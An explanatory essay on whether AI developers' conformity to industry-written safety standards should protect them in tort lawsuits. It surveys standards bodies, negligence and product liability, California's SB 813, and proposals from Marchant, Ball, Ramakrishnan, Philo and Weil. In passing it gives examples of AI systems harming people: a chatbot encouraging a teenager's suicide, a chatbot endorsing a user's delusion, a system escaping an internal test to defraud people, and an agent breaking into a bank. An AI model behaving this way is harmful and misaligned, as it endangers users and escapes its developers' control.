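# Industry-written safety standards as a legal defense for AI developers

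## Standards, standards bodies and the ways a lawsuit can use them

Companies that build AI systems help write many of the technical standards for those systems. If a system harms someone who then sues, the company can cite its compliance with such a standard as evidence that it took proper care. How far that evidence should protect the company is a question of tort law, the civil law under which people claim money from those who wrongfully harmed them. In the United States, state courts and legislatures make most of that law.

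Suppose a company sells a companion chatbot to teenagers. A user comes to serious harm after months of conversation, and the family sues. The company responds that it ran its safety program according to a published standard for managing AI risk, and that an outside auditor certified the program. Two of the company's engineers sat on the committee that drafted the standard. This defense is serious, since the committee may have understood the hazard better than any judge or regulator, but the company also helped write the standard it claims to have met.

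Standards have already come up in a trial over driving software, *Benavides v. Tesla*, which concerned a crash involving the company's Autopilot system. Tesla wanted to cite SAE J3016, a scale of driving-automation levels from the engineering society SAE, to show that its system was a "level 2" product that needed a driver's constant supervision. The plaintiffs objected that the document would prejudice the jury, but the judge allowed it, according to *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation* (Hurwitz and Lu, 2026). The wider question of how best practices adopted before any harm should affect liability afterwards is still unsettled. *Liability Rules and Standards* (2024), from the US Commerce Department agency NTIA, listed it among its open problems.

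### What a standard is

A standard is a written, agreed way of designing, testing or managing something. It is voluntary unless a law or a contract requires it. Some standards begin as one firm's property. For example, Adobe released the PDF format in 1993, and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) made it an open standard in 2008. Conformity means meeting a standard's requirements, whether the firm declares this itself or an outsider has checked it.

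Most technical standards used to define terms or make parts fit together. ISO's film speeds, for example, let any standard film work in nearly any camera. *Swords and Shields* (Marchant, 2025) describes how standards bodies have since moved into risk management, governance and privacy, partly because regulators cannot keep up with the technology. The newer standards are often process standards, which set out the procedures a firm must follow. A performance standard instead sets the required result, such as the maximum force on the head when a bicycle helmet goes through a specified drop test.

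ISO/IEC 42001, the best-known certifiable AI standard, sets requirements for a management system, meaning how an organization identifies risks, documents decisions and corrects problems. The AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is voluntary guidance of a similar kind. Neither limits how often a chatbot may give a dangerous answer. Hurwitz and Lu note that much of the work on measuring such things is in developers' own system cards and test reports, not in mature consensus documents. A certificate under ISO/IEC 42001 is therefore evidence about the organization, and only indirectly about the product. The family in the chatbot case could accept that the company had a sound risk process and still argue that the process never dealt with teenagers at risk of self-harm.

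### From proposal to ballot

A standards body is an organization whose committees draft and approve standards. Examples include ISO, the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), SAE, the product-safety organization UL, and the European bodies CEN and CENELEC. Their procedures differ in detail, but the AI Standards Hub finds that all of the major bodies it compares follow the same broad stages. First, a proposal has to show that the standard is needed, and then a working group of experts writes the draft.

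ISO's members, which are national standards bodies, vote on its standards. Under ISO's process, a proposal first goes to a three-month vote of the members that participate in the relevant committee. It needs a simple majority, and at least five members must support it and nominate experts. Those experts form a working group, acting as individuals rather than national delegates, and redraft the text until they agree. The committee then comments and votes on the text, in several rounds if necessary. Next, all full members have three months to vote. The text passes if two-thirds of the committee's participating members favor it and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are negative. A final two-month vote with the same thresholds takes place before publication.

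A company has no vote of its own in that sequence. It can supply experts to the working group and lobby its national body.

IEEE lets individuals, or in some projects organizations, vote on its standards, so it needs rules about who the voters are. IEEE SA's *Standards Board Operations Manual* requires meetings to be open and every participant to disclose an employer. Before a ballot, each voter chooses an interest category, such as producer, user or general interest, and no category may make up more than a third of the voting group. At least 75 percent of the group must return a ballot, and 75 percent of those voting yes or no must approve. Anyone may comment during a 60-day public review.

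The one-third cap applies to the voters, while IEEE SA requires the supervising committee to watch the working group that writes the text for dominance by any single interest, person or organization. The working group, or a part of it, also decides how to respond to comments from voters and the public. People who join the drafting therefore have more influence over the wording than one would expect from the voting rules alone.

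According to IEEE SA (2022), drafting a standard takes six months to more than three years, and the ballot takes another six months to more than a year. AI developers often release several models in that time.

### Three degrees of self-authorship

A self-authored standard is one written wholly or mainly by the firms it will be used to judge. The term covers quite different documents, and giving them all the same weight would be a mistake.

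A company's own policy is the extreme case, because the firm drafts it, interprets it and can amend it without anyone else's approval. One example is a frontier safety framework, in which a developer of the most capable AI models states which severe risks it tests for and what it will do about them.

When an industry group writes guidance, several firms at least have to persuade one another. The Frontier Model Forum, an association that AI developers support, says its top priority is to identify best practices and support standards development. Its members compete, but they share an interest in rules they can all meet.

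Even when most members of a committee come from industry, its formal standards go through the procedures described above, which give outsiders a chance to object and require the standards body to record an answer. Lawyers for injured people still complain that such standards are too lenient. Marchant replies that working groups often also include academics, officials and non-governmental organizations. He is an example himself, a law professor who chairs the IEEE group writing a recommended practice on how organizations should govern AI. Some judges look at how a committee worked and who sat on it before deciding how far to trust its standard.

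### What the injured person has to prove

The most familiar claim is negligence, the failure to take the care that a reasonable person or firm would have taken. The plaintiff has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care, fell short of it and thereby caused the harm. Conformity to a standard is relevant to whether the defendant fell short, because following the recommendations of a body of experts is some reason to think a firm behaved reasonably.

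Plaintiffs can also bring product liability claims. A design-defect claim alleges that a product's design makes it unreasonably dangerous. Depending on the state, courts ask whether the product was less safe than a consumer would expect, whether its risks outweighed its usefulness, or whether a reasonable alternative design would have avoided the injury. A failure-to-warn claim alleges that warnings about a danger were missing or inadequate, and a manufacturing-defect claim alleges that an item came out different from its intended design. Plaintiffs can often bring these claims in strict liability, which does not depend on whether the defendant was careless. Evidence that a product conformed to a standard is less suited to strict liability because it tends to draw attention from the product to the maker's conduct, and Pennsylvania's courts exclude it from strict-liability design cases for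 that reason. AI developers can also argue that a cloud-hosted model is a service, not a product.

Plaintiffs usually plead several of these theories together. Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI after the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. The *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* lists design defect and failure to warn under both strict liability and negligence, along with wrongful death and other claims. Three more suits against the company, reported in October 2026 in *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (Gibson, 2026), also combine product liability with negligence.

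OpenAI's responses to two lawsuits show that much of a case can depend on issues other than compliance with standards. In the Raine case, it argued that ChatGPT had not caused the death and had directed the teenager to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). In a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, it argued that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn, as Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports. A firm can win on causation or duty without having followed any standard, and full compliance would not settle either issue.

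Following a standard may also reduce the damages a firm owes, even where it does little to defeat the basic claim. Compensatory damages cover losses such as medical bills, lost income and suffering. Punitive damages come on top of these and punish reckless or malicious conduct. A firm can follow a standard and still be negligent, but it is much harder to show that such a firm consciously disregarded a danger. Hurwitz and Lu found that courts generally refuse punitive damages against defendants who complied with the relevant standards.

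### The ladder of legal effects

A liability shield is any rule or practice that reduces or removes a firm's legal responsibility for harm because the firm conformed to a standard. Shields vary greatly in strength, and the table lists them from weakest to strongest. In the table, "the ordinary claim" means everything the plaintiff would have to prove if no standard existed.

| Legal effect | What conformity does for the firm | What the injured person must still prove |
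|---|---|---|
| Admissible evidence | The jury may weigh it along with everything else | The ordinary claim |
| Rebuttable presumption | The court assumes due care, or a sound product, until the other side proves otherwise | The ordinary claim, with evidence strong enough to overturn the assumption |
| Affirmative defense | The claim fails if the firm raises the defense and proves it | The ordinary claim, while defeating the firm's proof that it conformed |
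| Safe harbor | A statute promises no liability, or none for certain claims, to a firm that meets stated conditions | That the firm missed a condition or the promise does not cover the claim, and then the ordinary claim |
| Preemption | Federal law displaces the state law behind the claim | Nothing can rescue a displaced claim; if the claim survives, the ordinary claim |

American courts mostly give compliance with industry standards the lowest level of legal weight. Hurwitz and Lu collected 107 cases in which industry standards mattered and concluded that compliance is almost never conclusive. Giving it more weight usually requires legislation.

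Because the plaintiff already carries the burden of proof, how much a rebuttable presumption helps the defendant depends on what the statute accepts as a rebuttal and on whether a judge can end the case early when the plaintiff has none. In a Texas case about a car that met federal safety standards, the plaintiff could rebut the presumption with evidence that one of those standards was inadequate to protect the public, which made the quality of the standard itself an issue in the case.

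Under EU law, including the AI Act, a firm that conforms to a harmonized standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. A harmonized standard is one that the European Commission has requested from a European standards body, and the presumption applies once the EU's Official Journal cites the standard. The presumption concerns regulatory compliance. Whether it also helps a firm sued by an injured person depends on each country's liability law.

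Evidence that a company was careless can overturn a presumption of due care, but not an affirmative defense that requires only conformity with a standard. If that standard covers only process, the company might win by proving that it kept the right records.

Safe harbors overlap with affirmative defenses, because a statute can protect a firm only if the firm proves that it qualifies. The protection can be very broad. Under a Michigan statute that the state's highest court applied in 2003, the manufacturer of a federally approved drug was "not liable", with a few listed exceptions. When NTIA asked for views on AI accountability, few commenters addressed safe harbors, and some of those doubted that AI companies should have one for harm their systems cause.

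Of the effects a standard can have in a lawsuit, only preemption depends on federal law, and it can stop a claim before a jury hears it. A private standard has no preemptive force on its own. It can gain some if a federal agency writes it into a binding rule, but courts do not infer preemption merely because detailed federal rules exist. Hurwitz and Lu suspect that many AI firms want standards partly to protect themselves from future lawsuits, and think that firms expecting this protection from regulatory compliance are often mistaken.

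### Standards as evidence against the firm

Plaintiffs can use the same standards. Marchant argues that conformity should be a "partial shield" for makers of autonomous vehicles, and that failure to conform should be a "partial sword" for the people they injure. A published standard makes it hard for a firm to claim that nobody had thought of the danger or knew of a precaution. Some courts even accept a standard that appeared after the product went on sale as evidence that a safer design was feasible, though it proves little about what the industry knew when sales began.

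A firm's departure from its own safety rules can also count as evidence of negligence if it increased the risk. A company that advertises its product as meeting a standard without having tested for it may face a claim for misrepresentation or breach of warranty. But an ambitious policy does not automatically create a legal duty to the public. Courts generally look for evidence that someone relied on the promise or that the firm's conduct made the danger worse.

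In the chatbot case, the certificate would open the company's files to this kind of scrutiny. If the standard called for a review of serious incidents, the family's lawyers would ask for the reviews, and a missing review could hurt the company more than never having adopted the standard.

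## The case for protecting developers who conform

If adopting a standard mainly gives plaintiffs more documents to ask for, a cautious company may prefer not to adopt one. People who want conformity to count in a developer's favor start from that worry but disagree about how much it should count. Gary Marchant wants courts to give conformity substantial weight as evidence. Dean Ball, an AI policy researcher, would bar one class of claims almost entirely. Fathom, an AI policy organization, proposed a similar idea to the California legislature, which passed a much weaker law in 2026.

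### Marchant's argument

Marchant, who chairs an IEEE working group on AI governance, makes his case about autonomous vehicles, but most of it applies to other AI systems. He begins with the "pacing problem", his term for regulators' failure to keep up with technology. In 2020 the US vehicle safety regulator said that it might be premature to write a standard for automated driving. Any federal vehicle standard must also rest on objective, repeatable tests, and a manufacturer can easily design a car to pass a test it knows in advance, while the dangerous situations are the ones nobody anticipated. Private bodies can at least revise their standards faster. UL, for example, published the second edition of its standard for autonomous products less than two years after the first.

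The people who know how to make such products safe also tend to work for the companies that make them. Marchant writes that government "generally lacks the front-line design and manufacturing expertise that exists in industry". Congress accepted a version of this view in 1996, when it told federal agencies to use private consensus standards unless doing so would be unlawful or impractical.

Negligence and design-defect claims both depend on what was reasonable, and jurors without technical training have little basis for judging that. If one expert testifies after a crash that the software should have braked earlier, and another that no system could have, a published standard gives the jury a benchmark that neither expert invented for the trial. Marchant also thinks jurors fear "exotic" technologies out of proportion to the danger, and punish a manufacturer more harshly when it sold the product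 as a safety improvement. Both tendencies make punitive damages more likely, and manufacturers fear those most.

His last premise is that companies have little incentive to conform to safety standards. A company gains by adopting a standard for a plug or a file format because its products then work with everyone else's. A safety standard offers no such benefit, costs money to meet and adds legal responsibility. When Marchant published his article in July 2025, experts from vehicle manufacturers had helped write the safety standards for autonomous vehicles, but no manufacturer had publicly committed to conform to any of them.

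Marchant wants liability law to give developers the reward they now lack for conforming to private standards. Courts would admit the standards as evidence and give them real weight, and state legislatures would pass statutes recognizing their significance, especially for punitive damages. Conforming would then partly protect a firm from liability, while failing to conform could expose it to punitive damages. Since most courts already admit such standards, Marchant is mainly asking for more weight and more predictability.

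Marchant imagines a plaintiff's lawyer telling the jury that other manufacturers met the standard while the defendant cut corners. A lawyer can make that argument only if other manufacturers have conformed, so legal protection must persuade some firms to conform before the others face this threat.

### The charge of industry bias

Marchant concedes that technical committees consist mainly of industry experts and that their standards could favor industry. He replies that outsiders can join and that standards bodies generally work by consensus, which makes it harder for one bloc to impose a standard. He adds that the engineers who take part usually want to advance safety, not "to tilt the outcome of future litigation in favor of their employers". If a standard is still too lenient, the plaintiff's lawyer can tell the jury so.

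The claim about engineers' motives has the least support. Marchant cites a product liability treatise, but the passage he quotes describes how standards organizations work with industry to keep their codes practicable as well as useful. This describes a compromise between safety and practicality and doesn't show what the engineers want. Good motives would not be enough anyway, since a conscientious engineer may still accept without question her employer's view of what is affordable.

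Openness and consensus are better answers, to the extent that outsiders actually take part. A Wisconsin appeals court upheld the exclusion of a ladder standard, reasoning that it was not evidence of industry custom because its committee included people from outside the industry. Marchant criticizes the decision, arguing that courts should encourage that kind of balance instead of penalizing it.

The best answer to the charge is probably that plaintiffs can attack the standard. Harry Philo, a plaintiffs' lawyer, wrote in 1965 that codes represent "a compromise between the safe and unsafe practice", but even he thought that both sides could use them to advantage. Plaintiffs can attack the standard only because Marchant's shield is partial. If conforming to the standard ended the case, the jury would never hear that it was weak.

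### What Marchant leaves open

Marchant lists several difficulties that he doesn't claim to have solved. If only some companies follow a standard, it may not reflect what the industry as a whole expects, yet ignoring it would deny those companies any credit for taking more care than their rivals. He seems inclined to give them the credit. He is less sure how courts should choose between competing standards. They might favor the most widely adopted one or the most stringent. Another difficulty is that the main standards for autonomous vehicles cover different parts of the safety problem, so a manufacturer might meet two of the five he lists and ask for two-fifths of the protection.

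A more serious problem for Marchant's argument is that conformity is hard to prove. When he wrote, no outside body certified compliance with any of the autonomous-vehicle standards. A standard was supposed to settle disputes between experts, but without certification the experts would instead dispute whether the company had met a complicated technical document, and jurors would have to decide. Marchant suggests third-party certification as a useful step.

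AI management standards already have certifiers, so a chatbot company could prove conformity more easily than a carmaker could. It would have more trouble meeting another of Marchant's conditions, that the standard must address the risk at issue in the case. The teenager's family would contest that point.

Some obstacles are mundane. Standards bodies hold the copyright in their documents and usually charge a couple of hundred dollars per copy, so someone has to buy copies for the judge and jury.

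### Ball's licensed certifiers

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes much stronger protection against a narrower set of claims. These claims arise when a customer harms someone else by misusing a frontier model, for example to commit fraud. Under negligence law, the victim might recover damages from the developer by showing that it took too little care to prevent the misuse.

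Ball thinks this is the wrong way to govern a technology on which much of the economy will depend. A fraud victim can't sue the phone company just because the swindler used a telephone, and Ball would treat AI developers similarly. Courts normally limit negligence to harms the defendant could reasonably foresee, but he doubts this limit would hold for AI. Intelligence goes into everything people do, so it is hard to name a misuse that the maker of a human-level system could not have foreseen.

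Ball also objects on practical grounds that plaintiffs tend to sue whoever has the most money. His example is Manus, an AI agent that a Chinese startup built with models from Alibaba and the American developer Anthropic. If someone used it to cause harm, Anthropic would be the easiest target regardless of its share of the blame. Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, could never match the safeguards on a closed model, so Ball expects negligence to work like strict liability for them. He also objects that the first real standards for AI would come from "judges and juries with no particular expertise on the topic", in whatever order the lawsuits arrived.

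The comparison with telephones is open to challenge because a phone company doesn't compose what its callers say, while an AI developer trains the system that produces the answer and can train it to refuse. Ball himself points out that many of the protected platform industries are among the most heavily regulated in the country. His proposal would therefore replace lawsuits over misuse with a different kind of oversight.

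A legislature would set up a commission to license private certifying bodies, which would have to show technical and legal credibility and independence from industry. Each body would publish its own safety and security standards. Joining would be voluntary, and developers that joined would face an annual audit. In return, a certified developer would get a safe harbor from all tort liability for misuse by others.

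Other claims would survive:

- Someone injured on the company's premises could still sue, as could a worker with an ordinary workplace claim.
- Claims under civil rights, consumer protection and other statutes would be unaffected.
- The developer would remain liable for harm from its own use of a model, such as a system that escaped an internal test and began defrauding people.
- Reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent conduct would forfeit the safe harbor.

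The safe harbor therefore shields developers only from liability for ordinary carelessness about misuse. The family's claim in the chatbot case might fall outside it, because a teenager who confides in a companion chatbot is using the product for its intended purpose. The company might answer that he had broken its terms of use. A statute based on Ball's plan would need a definition of misuse precise enough to settle that dispute.

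Competing certifiers might try to attract developers by going easy on them. Under Ball's proposal, the commission could revoke the license of a certifier it found negligent, and every developer under that certifier would lose its protection. Careful companies would therefore have a reason to avoid lax certifiers. Ball calls this a blunt instrument and intends it only for serious misconduct. Even then, the commission might hesitate to use it, since developers that had done nothing wrong would also lose their protection.

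Ball also argues that tort law compensates people inefficiently. He cites estimates that victims receive about half of what tort litigation pays out, compared with 85 percent under the federal program for vaccine injuries. But his plan has no compensation fund. Someone it barred from suing the developer could still sue the customer who misused the model, but that customer might have no money.

A full safe harbor would prevent plaintiffs from challenging a weak standard in court, so the plan relies heavily on the certifiers' independence. Ball expects certifiers to recruit some staff from AI companies and suggests precautions such as making employees sell their financial stakes, keeping recent industry employees off the boards and capping the share of staff with industry experience.

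He was more open to standards written by companies in an earlier essay in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. One compromise he suggested would have let companies or a standards body write the best practices and given firms that met them an "effective safe harbor". In the newsletter's comments, he argued that society should not leave such technical decisions to "random judges and juries". A reader asked why a "financially conflicted group" should set its own standard of due care, but thought an arrangement with public oversight looked much better.

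Ball would accept weaker protection if necessary. A legislature could limit the safe harbor to smaller incidents, such as those with less than $500 million in property damage. Above the limit, a certified developer would get a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care, or no protection. Alternatively, a rebuttable presumption could replace the safe harbor and apply to every tort claim. That version would let more victims take their claims to court, but it would also help the developer against claims unrelated to misuse. Ball expects some companies would then not join.

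### Fathom's certificate and California's SB 813

Ball was a fellow at Fathom when he published the framework. Andrew Freedman, Fathom's chief strategic officer, makes a simpler argument about hindsight. At a policy event covered by MeriTalk, he described a developer facing a negligence suit years after building a model for autonomous vehicles. The judge and jury would have to work out what the company had and hadn't done a decade earlier, which he called "not a great way to create good industry practices". Fathom wanted private organizations to certify companies that met a "heightened standard of care". Certification would be optional, and a certified company could cite it in a negligence case as proof of care.

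Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813, which Fathom sponsored, turned the idea into a California bill in 2025. Under the early version, the state attorney general would designate the certifiers, and a certificate in force at the time of the injury would give the defendant an affirmative defense to claims for personal injury or property damage. The only exception was intentional misconduct. That version lacked two limits in Ball's plan, which covered only misuse by others and withheld protection from reckless or grossly negligent developers.

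In *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), the California Senate Judiciary Committee described a possible case in which a company installs certified driving software in its fleet, notices serious safety problems, and sends the vehicles out anyway, killing a pedestrian. The family would be unable to recover damages from either the company or the developer. The committee also noted that certifiers would audit their own independence, and that Fathom considered itself one of the few organizations likely to qualify as a certifier.

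Academics and civil society experts who supported the bill told the committee that independent experts could keep up with AI while remaining accountable to government. Opponents included plaintiffs' lawyers and industry. The Consumer Attorneys of California argued that a company could already cite its compliance with a good standard in court, and that people harmed under an inadequate one should not lose their rights. TechNet, a technology trade association, objected partly to the independence that was meant to answer the charge of bias. It feared that industry would have too little say and preferred established bodies such as ISO.

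McNerney agreed to replace the affirmative defense with a rebuttable presumption of due care, available only to developers. A plaintiff could overcome it with admissible evidence that the court found contrary to the presumption. The committee approved the bill 10–0, but by January 2026 the presumption no longer appeared among the provisions that the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses listed in *SB 813* (2026). Fathom still supported the bill and compared the bill's certifiers to the private board that writes US accounting standards. TechNet now complained that the scheme "lacks clear incentives".

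In July, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, in *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), set out an amendment on the role of audits in lawsuits. Further amendments in August removed a planned state commission and state-written safety standards, and the software trade group BSA welcomed these changes. The governor signed the bill on September 9, 2026.

The final text of *SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026) gives a state agency until January 1, 2028 to set requirements and criteria for designating "independent verification organizations". Developers don't have to use one. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit under a standard identified through the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Failing to meet such a standard does not by itself create liability.

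California therefore gave Marchant part of what he wanted from legislatures, a statute recognizing that this evidence matters, but added no special protection against punitive damages. It also let courts decide how much weight to give an audit, much as the Consumer Attorneys had said they already could. The clause applies to any completed audit, however well the system did, so a plaintiff could presumably introduce an unfavorable one.

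## The case for giving conformity limited weight or none

California's formula, under which an audit is relevant but not conclusive, is close to how American courts have treated industry practice since a 1932 case over two tugboats. Some critics of stronger protection would keep that rule and treat conformity as one piece of evidence about whether a firm took care. Others would hold a developer liable for serious harm however carefully it had worked, so a certificate of conformity would have little effect on liability.

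### The tugs without radios

In March 1928 the tugs *Montrose* and *T.J. Hooper* were each towing three coal barges from Norfolk, Virginia, to New York. They passed the Delaware Breakwater, where they could have taken shelter, in fair weather around midnight on March 8. Before noon the next day a gale was blowing off New Jersey, and the last barge in each tow eventually sank with its cargo.

A weather station at Arlington broadcast forecasts at ten in the morning and ten at night. Four other tows had taken shelter at the breakwater that afternoon, after a morning report that predicted only increasing winds. The evening report predicted worse weather, with winds becoming "fresh to strong", but neither tug received it. The only radio sets on board were the masters' own, which were out of order. The master of the *Montrose* testified that he would have taken shelter if he had heard a report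 like that one.

In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), coal barges sank in a storm, and the coal's owner sued the barges' owner, who sued the tugs that had been towing them. One question was whether the tugs were excused for lacking working radios because their industry had not generally adopted them. Judge Learned Hand, writing for the Second Circuit, accepted that common practice is usually reasonable practice, but wrote that a whole trade "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices". An industry could therefore never set its own test, and "Courts must in the end say what is required". An adequate radio cost little and worked fairly reliably, and advance warning mattered because a tug towing half a mile of loaded barges could do little once a storm arrived. The court held the tugs liable. It also held the barges liable because they had leaked and their pumps had failed.

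Hand's famous passage went further than the case required. He found "no custom at all" for the court to overrule, since one company supplied its tugs with radios and the rest relied on their crews. When some people in a trade have thought a device necessary, he wrote, a court can at least say that they were right and "the others too slack". At trial, though, a witness for the tugs' own owner said that 90 percent of coastal tugs had radios, according to Quimbee's *The T.J. Hooper*, a summary of the trial court's ruling. Both accounts can be true if most of those radios belonged to crew members. Either way, the owner could not point to a settled practice that it had followed, so the court did not have to decide how to treat a firm that had followed one.

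The case also concerned an unwritten custom. A committee that has debated a hazard and published a standard arguably deserves more deference than a trade that never considered the hazard. Later courts have still applied Hand's rule to written standards. In *Lees v. Carthage College* (2013), another federal appeals court repeated that "even formal industry standards are not dispositive" of negligence. Hand's opinion is good authority for letting courts overrule an industry, but he was reviewing a judge's decision, so it does little to answer Gary Marchant's worry about jurors.

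### Ramakrishnan's defense of negligence

Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, applies this tradition to the most capable AI models in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He wants negligence to remain the main basis for suing their developers. Product liability covers only products that have been sold or distributed, while negligence also covers a developer that stores a model so carelessly that it is stolen, or lets a system escape from an internal test.

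Negligence also lets a court count benefits that the developer can't collect. A model that finds flaws in software will help some attackers, but it may help defenders more. If the developer had to pay for every attack but earned only a fraction of what defenders gained, it might withhold the model even when releasing it would do more good than harm.

Under this approach, a standard works better as a minimum than as a defense. In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (2024), Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung point out that courts treat a failure to follow safety standards as strong evidence of negligence, but that even compliance with binding regulations is usually "necessary, but not sufficient" to avoid liability. They see an advantage in leaving the final decision to courts across many states, because an industry will find them harder to capture than a single agency. Those courts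 may also be harder to capture than a single standards committee.

Plaintiffs have difficulty proving what the developer did wrong because even outside experts often have ties to the industry. Ramakrishnan notes that former employees of AI companies founded many of the leading outside testing groups. Some of these founders probably still own shares in the companies, and the groups depend on the companies for access to their models. Plaintiffs may therefore have all the documents they need but no expert willing to explain them to a jury.

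His solution is a "behavioral malfunction doctrine." The plaintiff would show that the model behaved in a clearly flawed way, for example by encouraging a teenager to commit suicide or by endorsing a psychotic user's belief that his mother was plotting to kill him. That would be enough to send the question of negligence to the jury, without expert testimony about the developer's methods. The jury could infer negligence from the behavior but would not have to. The plaintiff would still have to prove that the model caused the injury. In a more aggressive version, the developer would be found negligent unless it persuaded the jury that it had been careful.

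The idea extends an old rule, *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), which allows a jury to infer negligence from the kind of accident that negligence ordinarily causes. Courts would need a way to recognize a malfunction. Ramakrishnan suggests asking whether the behavior would have been a crime or an intentional tort if a person had done it, or whether it violated a clear public expectation of safety. A third test is whether the model acted against the developer's specific intentions. Under that test, courts could use a company's published account of how its model should behave to decide whether the model malfunctioned.

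In the chatbot case, the family could put the conversations before the jury without first showing a flaw in the company's safety program. The company could still introduce its certificate, and the jurors would weigh it against what the chatbot had said. OpenAI's answer in the Raine case, which Ramakrishnan quotes, is an example of such a defense. The company said that GPT-4o, the model involved, had passed "state-of-the-art testing regarding user mental health", and cited a safety scorecard that OpenAI itself publishes. A jury may find that persuasive, but under Ramakrishnan's rule a company's own scorecard could not keep the case from reaching a jury.

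He acknowledges that his doctrine has a drawback. Plaintiffs who don't have to prove carelessness have less reason to investigate a company's safety practices, and such investigations have exposed dangerous products in other industries. He expects plaintiffs to keep investigating, because evidence of bad conduct raises the damages. The early suits against OpenAI support this expectation, since several already allege that it cut short its safety testing to launch a product sooner.

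### The incentive not to look

Ramakrishnan concedes that liability of any kind may discourage companies from investigating hazards. An investigation creates records, and if someone is later hurt, those records may help prove that the product caused the injury and that the company knew of the danger. Proof that the company knew can expose it to punitive damages. The company can also cite its research as evidence of care, but a cautious lawyer may still think it safer not to do the research.

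Makers of toxic chemicals have long faced the same temptation. Ramakrishnan thinks it is more worrying in AI, because regulators put more pressure on chemical and car companies to test and report, and because society depends heavily on AI developers to discover what their systems can do. Strict liability would not remove the problem. The plaintiff would have to prove little besides causation, so evidence of causation would be even more damaging. He gives the example of a developer deciding whether to let anyone download a model or to offer it only through a service that logs its use. Victims of a cyberattack will find it harder to trace the attack to a downloaded copy, so strict liability gives the developer a reason to allow downloads, even though that is riskier. Under negligence, a jury could hold that choice against the developer.

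Ramakrishnan suggests several changes that legislatures could consider. A developer found liable might owe extra damages if it had not hired competent, independent outsiders to look for the kind of risk that caused the harm. After a catastrophe, it might owe extra damages for leaving out a precaution that at least one comparable developer had used. The second proposal would put into a statute what Hand said about the one towing company that supplied radios. Ramakrishnan doubts that any of these changes would be enough and concludes that the law must require developers to investigate risks under independent supervision.

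Supporters of a safe harbor could use the same concession. If fear of lawsuits stops companies from testing, the law could promise protection to those that test and report what they find. That argument supports protection only under a standard that requires real investigation, not one that a firm can satisfy by keeping its paperwork in order.

### Philo's charge against industry codes

Harry Philo called safety codes a compromise between safe and unsafe practice, and thought they generally required "much less than due care". In *Use of Safety Standards, Codes and Practices in Tort Litigation* (1965), he told fellow plaintiffs' lawyers to start every case from the premise that the defendant's entire industry was negligent.

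Philo blamed this partly on how standards came about. The American Standards Association, a forerunner of today's American National Standards Institute, said that it approved standards the interested groups had already agreed on and did not write them itself. Those groups, Philo wrote, included companies with forty injuries per million hours worked as well as companies with fewer than one. He called the result a "low-level consensus".

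Major industries had developed safety codes for their factories and cut injuries sharply because they had to compensate injured workers. But they spent little on the safety of their products, because few injured customers sued. In his view, an industry's code showed the level of safety beyond which further precautions would cost the industry more than the lawsuits they prevented.

Philo was an advocate writing for advocates, and he did not test his claim by comparing codes with accident records. Still, his account of the financial incentives raises a problem with letting conformity protect firms. If lawsuits push an industry to improve its codes, protecting every firm that follows the current code removes some of the pressure to write a better one.

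He did not want courts to ignore codes, but he thought a defendant should be allowed to cite its industry's practices as evidence of care only if an expert would testify that those practices were reasonably safe. The chatbot company would then need a witness to defend the management standard itself as a way of protecting teenagers, which is harder than proving that the company met it.

### Weil's argument for strict liability

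Philo attacked the codes but still thought liability should depend on whether a company had taken due care. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who works on AI governance, would drop that test for frontier AI. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, he compares frontier AI with blasting and with keeping a tiger. If a neighbor's tiger bites off someone's hand, the neighbor is liable even after taking reasonable precautions. The legal term for such activities is "abnormally dangerous", meaning that they are uncommon and can put others at great risk even when done carefully. If courts put frontier AI in that category, a developer could fully meet an excellent standard and still owe damages.

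Weil's case against negligence begins with harms that nobody knows how to avoid. In a 2026 manuscript that Ramakrishnan quotes, Weil describes failures caused by "emergent behaviors that current science cannot predict or prevent". If no reasonable precaution existed, the developer was not negligent in omitting one. A company that had followed the best available standard would then have a complete defense, and the victim would bear the loss.

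Weil also argues that negligence makes causation too hard to prove. If a developer carelessly skipped a safety test, the victim must show that the test would have prevented the injury, perhaps because the developer would have seen the result and delayed the release. Examining the model's inner workings may not help the victim prove this. Renee Henson similarly argues in *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds* (2024) that strict liability suits a technology whose creators admit they do not know what it can do.

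Strict liability alone would not deal with the worst disasters. If an AI system caused more damage than its developer could pay for, most of the victims' claims would be worthless, and the developer would have had no financial reason to worry about the part it could not pay. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a summary of Weil's main law review article, therefore calls for wider use of punitive damages. They would apply to what AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), a podcast interview, calls "nearly catastrophic" events. For example, an AI agent might break into a bank and steal a modest sum in a way that suggests it could easily have done far worse. Ordinary damages would cover only the theft. Punitive damages would also charge the developer for the disaster it had risked, while it still had money to pay. Under this proposal, firms that conform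 to standards would lose much of their present protection against punitive damages, which Marchant says manufacturers fear most.

Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* also discusses requiring developers to carry liability insurance and putting part of the punitive damages into an AI safety fund. He would have legislatures announce the new rules before the first suitable case, since developers can only respond to a penalty they expect. He accepts that liability cannot address some risks. As he writes in *The Limits of Liability* (2024), governments are often immune from suit, and officials care more about political consequences than financial ones, so liability would do little if a government took over the leading developers.

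### Replies to Weil

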